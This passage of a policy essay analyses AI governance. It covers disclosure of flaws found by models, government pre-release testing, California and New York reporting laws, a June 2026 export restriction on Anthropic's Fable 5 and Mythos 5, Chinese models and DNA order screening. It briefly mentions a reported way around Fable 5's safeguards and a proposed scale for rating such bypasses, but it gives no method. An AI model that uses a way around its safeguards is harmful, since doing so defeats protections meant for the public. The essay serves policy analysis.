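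The volume of reports is the harder problem. A deadline for each report is realistic only if the maintainer can start work when the report arrives. If each of curl's 45 reports took four hours to check, one person would need more than four weeks of full-time work before fixing anything. Anthropic's promise to agree on a pace matters more to a small project than the length of the deadline. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it has largely stopped negotiating over individual reports because doing so takes too long.

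### Who should have the model first

Limited early access was meant to reduce the number of flaws before attackers had similar tools. The software developer Simon Willison supported it on launch day. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he expected comparable abilities to spread soon and thought the industry needed time to prepare.

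Partners had only a short head start before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with its cybersecurity filter, on 9 June. By then the ledger listed 27 fixed flaws. Partners had probably repaired many more in their own software, but volunteers who were not partners had to wait for a report. Early access protects the organisations a company thinks to invite, and it gives a few large firms advance knowledge of flaws in software that everyone uses.

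General access would let a small software company examine its own code without an invitation, but it would also give attackers the same tool and let any stranger send a maintainer hundreds of unchecked reports. Anthropic has since moved towards a compromise in which its public models can look for flaws but not write exploits, vetted professionals can apply for wider access through the Cyber Verification Program, and maintainers can ask for free scans. This seems better than either extreme, because maintainers can find flaws without waiting for an invitation and can choose when to receive the results. Maintainers still need people to check those results, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was also short of people to do this.

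### The elliptic-curve seeds

Some security discoveries don't need a period of secrecy. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web connections and digital signatures. Several widely used US standards generate their curves from published starting numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 and never explained where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to create a backdoor, a hidden weakness that only it could use.

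If a finder can show that the seeds have an innocent origin, there is no vendor to warn and no patch to wait for. Publishing the full explanation would not help attackers, because the seeds are already public and users generate their secret keys separately. It would give other people a reason to trust the curves, and outsiders could check it immediately by generating the same seeds themselves, rather than waiting for a sealed file to be opened.

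If research on the same question had uncovered a backdoor instead, the finder would need to warn the makers of browsers and operating systems privately first.

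## What governments have required and restricted

Anthropic set its own deadlines for disclosing software flaws, and in November it changed them. Developers can change their filters, vetting schemes and publication rules just as freely, unless a government makes part of them compulsory. A government can require tests before release, demand reports, or control access to a model or to the physical materials an attacker would need. The American and European rules on the most advanced models mostly concern reports. Testing in the US and Britain is still voluntary. The US government has cut off access to a leading American model once, without warning, and reversed the decision 18 days later.

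### Testing before release

CAISI, a US government office, examines advanced AI models before release for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Developers take part by voluntary agreement, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to provide unreleased models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had recently renegotiated their agreements. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

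Federal guidance on misuse is also voluntary, and it has moved slowly. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, released the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) in January 2025 and closed the comment period on 15 March. Digital Policy Alert, a public tracker of technology rules, gives the status as processing the comments and lists no later step in its entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

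President Trump added a second kind of review on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model does well enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

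The review covers only cybersecurity. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, so biological testing still depends on CAISI's agreements. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The prosecution provision does not restrict discussion of hacking.

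Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration finished the voluntary framework in August but does not plan to publish it. The public does not know which models the framework covers, where the threshold lies or who the trusted partners are. Classifying the tests makes sense for the same reasons other evaluators withhold their prompts. The case for hiding how officials choose partners is much weaker. A partner can repair its own software before competitors see the model, and companies left out can't challenge a selection rule they have never read. Anthropic published the names of its main partners when it launched Project Glasswing.

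Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation and has no statutory power to block a release. It tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, alongside the US government and private groups. Together, these testers and Anthropic's teams spent thousands of hours on the work, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

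### What developers must report and may redact

California and New York have gone further by requiring developers to publish documents about catastrophic risk. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws share most of their wording. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

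Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Developers that don't follow the code must meet the Act's requirements another way. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

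| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments | The same | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What the developer may remove | Whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | The same | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
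| What the regulator receives | Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months, and incident reports | The same | The full framework and model report, and incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In both states, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

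Both state laws require the developer to describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither requires the developer to send that text to anyone. An attorney general investigating a violation could presumably demand it, but otherwise officials see only the published version. The EU code is better in this respect because the regulator gets the whole model report, except for redactions that national security law requires.

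Trade secrets are on the list for commercial reasons, so it matters that developers describe each cut honestly. Readers can tell what was cut and why from a note such as "We removed two paragraphs on a pathogen test for public safety", but a developer that writes only "we removed confidential material" could be hiding an embarrassing result. Developers can also omit information without redacting it, because the laws require only summaries of assessments and their results. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no refusal rate, and neither law specifically requires one.

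California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk limit what officials learn more than the redaction rules do. Both states define it as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion makes uplift, the help a model adds beyond what is already public, part of the legal test, though a model that gathers scattered public facts into a working plan would be hard to classify.

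The definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang closely supervised a model while it attacked a hospital, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition, however much the model helped.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, and they generally have to report misuse only after it has caused catastrophic harm. Anthropic's five cases of biological research, in which nobody is known to have been harmed, would probably not qualify under either law, so publishing them would still be voluntary. This seems the most serious gap, because other developers and the authorities could learn from near misses.

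The public sees even less, because both states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from their public records laws. California will publish combined, anonymous information about incidents from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. California also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain managers. The law does not mention reports to journalists, so an employee who thinks officials have ignored a warning has less protection in going to the press.

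These laws regulate developers' conduct. They prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk but do not list subjects that a model must refuse to discuss. In California, a large developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the maximum rises to $3 million after a first violation. The best objection to these laws is that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger. The California Legislature itself found that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might then require further legislation.

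### The June restriction on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released the AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of either model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any authority to license AI models, but the Commerce Department used export law, which the disclaimer did not affect.

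The requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law treats some transfers to a foreigner in the United States as exports to that person's home country. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and the requirement took effect immediately. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check every user's nationality.

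Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and later traced this to a report by Amazon researchers. The two explanations are compatible, since a weakness in the safeguards would matter more if a foreign intelligence service could use it. But the letter did not say which military uses the models made possible.

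Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that a narrow weakness was not a good reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restriction.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, a list of trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received no such letter but was limiting the release at the government's request.

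Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day with the additional classifier, which flagged harmless coding requests more often. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

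Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail, promising designated officials early access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant weaknesses, and its reports on misuse before publication. It is sensible to share these with people who can test them. But a company that has just lost its main product for more than two weeks is poorly placed to refuse the next request, and the public would find it hard to tell whether it was cooperating willingly or under pressure.

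There is little evidence that the restriction prevented any harm. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. If that is right, a Chinese intelligence service could have got the same help from a Chinese model as from Fable 5. But Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an interest in the result. It also reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with a worldwide suspension over the old ones. Officials may have had classified evidence to the contrary, but the letter did not refer to any.

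The legal basis was also doubtful. A person who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers but never obtains the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

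Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to copy a model, so access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay finds this unconvincing because the export rules do not apply the same reasoning to ordinary compiled software. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, but giving that program to a foreigner in the United States still does not count as exporting it to their home country.

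An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Members of Congress had already asked Lutnick about this new use of export law in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

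Unlike a misuse safeguard, the restriction applied to a product regardless of how customers used it, and it had no exemption for legitimate users for the first two weeks. People who used Fable 5 to translate recipes lost access along with anyone trying to attack a power company. None of the published conditions concerned political opinions. But Dawn also reported that the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. There is no public evidence that this dispute influenced the June letter. A published standard and a review by several agencies would have made it easier to dismiss the suspicion that it did.

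### Chinese models and China's own controls

In November, a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb and DoorDash among the examples. The chairs called the trend a security risk that would take years to undo. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them.

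The report has no legal force. The ban it proposes would apply to products, but a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how easily someone could misuse it. A hospital that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own isolated computers need not send any data to China. The chairs' concern is more reasonable for power stations and weapons contractors, because nobody can inspect billions of parameters thoroughly enough to rule out a hidden weakness. Even there, the ban would protect the buyers but would not hinder attackers, because attackers do not follow federal contracting rules.

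China proposed its own controls on 16 October. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department treated access alone as an export.

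China's draft export list exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

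The draft could restrict unpublished information, such as a training method that a Chinese company wants to share with a foreign partner, because it covers technology as well as finished models. Officials could use a rule about misuse to keep a commercial advantage. The draft might also slow the supply of new open-weight models, which scientists elsewhere use when an American model refuses harmless work.

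### Checking orders for DNA

Someone who learns how to make a virus still needs physical materials to make it. Many laboratories buy made-to-order DNA. Sellers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If there is a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. A vaccine laboratory can usually explain its order and receive the DNA, but the seller should refuse an anonymous buyer with no plausible purpose.

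Screening orders for synthetic DNA does not restrict speech. People can still discuss the virus, publish an essay calling the checks useless, or argue that the government exaggerates the danger. The screening applies only when someone asks a company to turn a sequence into a molecule. It works regardless of which model or textbook the customer used, so it is a useful backstop as information becomes harder to contain.

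American law restricts who may possess a list of dangerous pathogens, as well as genetic material that can directly produce infectious forms of the viruses on that list. Its rules on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids are weaker. Under the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), scientists with federal money were supposed to buy only from sellers that screened, but the framework placed no duty on a seller whose customers were all privately funded. In May 2025 an executive order on biological research required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed that deadline. Bills that would require sellers to screen have come before Congress since at least 2023.

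In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a general duty to screen DNA orders as part of a draft Biotech Act. The European Union had no such duty at the time. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to approve such a proposal before it can become law.

Screening misses buyers who go to a seller that doesn't screen, perhaps in another country. Some laboratories also own machines that make DNA, so a rule for sellers needs a matching rule for the makers of those machines. The checks also depend on software, which needed patches after Microsoft's study. These weaknesses are reasons to broaden the rules and update them often, but they give little reason to prefer controls on what people may read, which have the same difficulty with foreign sources and restrict far more legitimate activity.

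### The proposals compared

The main proposals differ in what they would restrict, and each is open to a different objection.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: outside evaluation, continual disclosure, and a statutory power to block unsafe releases | Developers' conduct, and products | Officials could misuse the power to block, and large companies can afford the process more easily |
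| SecureBio: public models refuse help with catastrophic harm and some specialist work, but verified scientists can get the specialist help | Information from models | The boundary depends on specialists' judgement, and outsiders cannot check all of it |
| Remote Access Security Act: export controls on the use of technology over the internet | Products | It could cut off foreign customers with no link to any military |
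| House chairs: no Chinese models in federal contract work or sensitive infrastructure | Products | A model's origin is a poor measure of its danger |
| Compulsory DNA screening | Materials | Buyers can turn to sellers in countries without the rule |
| Trump administration: voluntary cooperation and no robust regulation | Nothing new by statute | Officials must improvise when they become alarmed |

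BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals, implies that some prompts a public model should refuse are suitable for verified scientists. This is the only proposal in the table aimed directly at what a model tells its users, so it needs the narrowest boundary. SecureBio has a good reason to withhold the name of the subject on which models failed most often. But if a legislature adopted a similar standard, researchers would need a way to challenge a rule they could not fully read.

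Anthropic's proposal is the most ambitious. The company wanted governments to require external evaluators even before the June letter cut off its models. In its response to the letter, it accepted that officials should be able to block an unsafe release and asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company that has already paid for extensive testing stands to gain from a law that makes its competitors do the same, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

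A legal power to block releases would need an agreed way to judge how serious a weakness is, and in June there was none. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a method of getting around safeguards on how much more it lets people do than existing tools (its uplift), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the weakness behind the June letter would have scored low on uplift. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models that officials would judge by it, so a government should have its own experts set the final version.

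The Trump administration rejects most of this in principle. On 19 November the president told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Supporters can point out that models change faster than laws, and that a voluntary programme can revise its tests within weeks. They can also argue that companies share more with officials who will not fine them.

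The June restriction counts heavily against this view. Without a statute defining when the government may stop a release, the department relied on a disputed reading of export law, gave the company no hearing and disconnected every customer worldwide. A law with a published threshold, a deadline for officials to present their evidence and a right of appeal would probably have restricted Anthropic less. It would also have given the government firmer grounds to act if the danger had been real.
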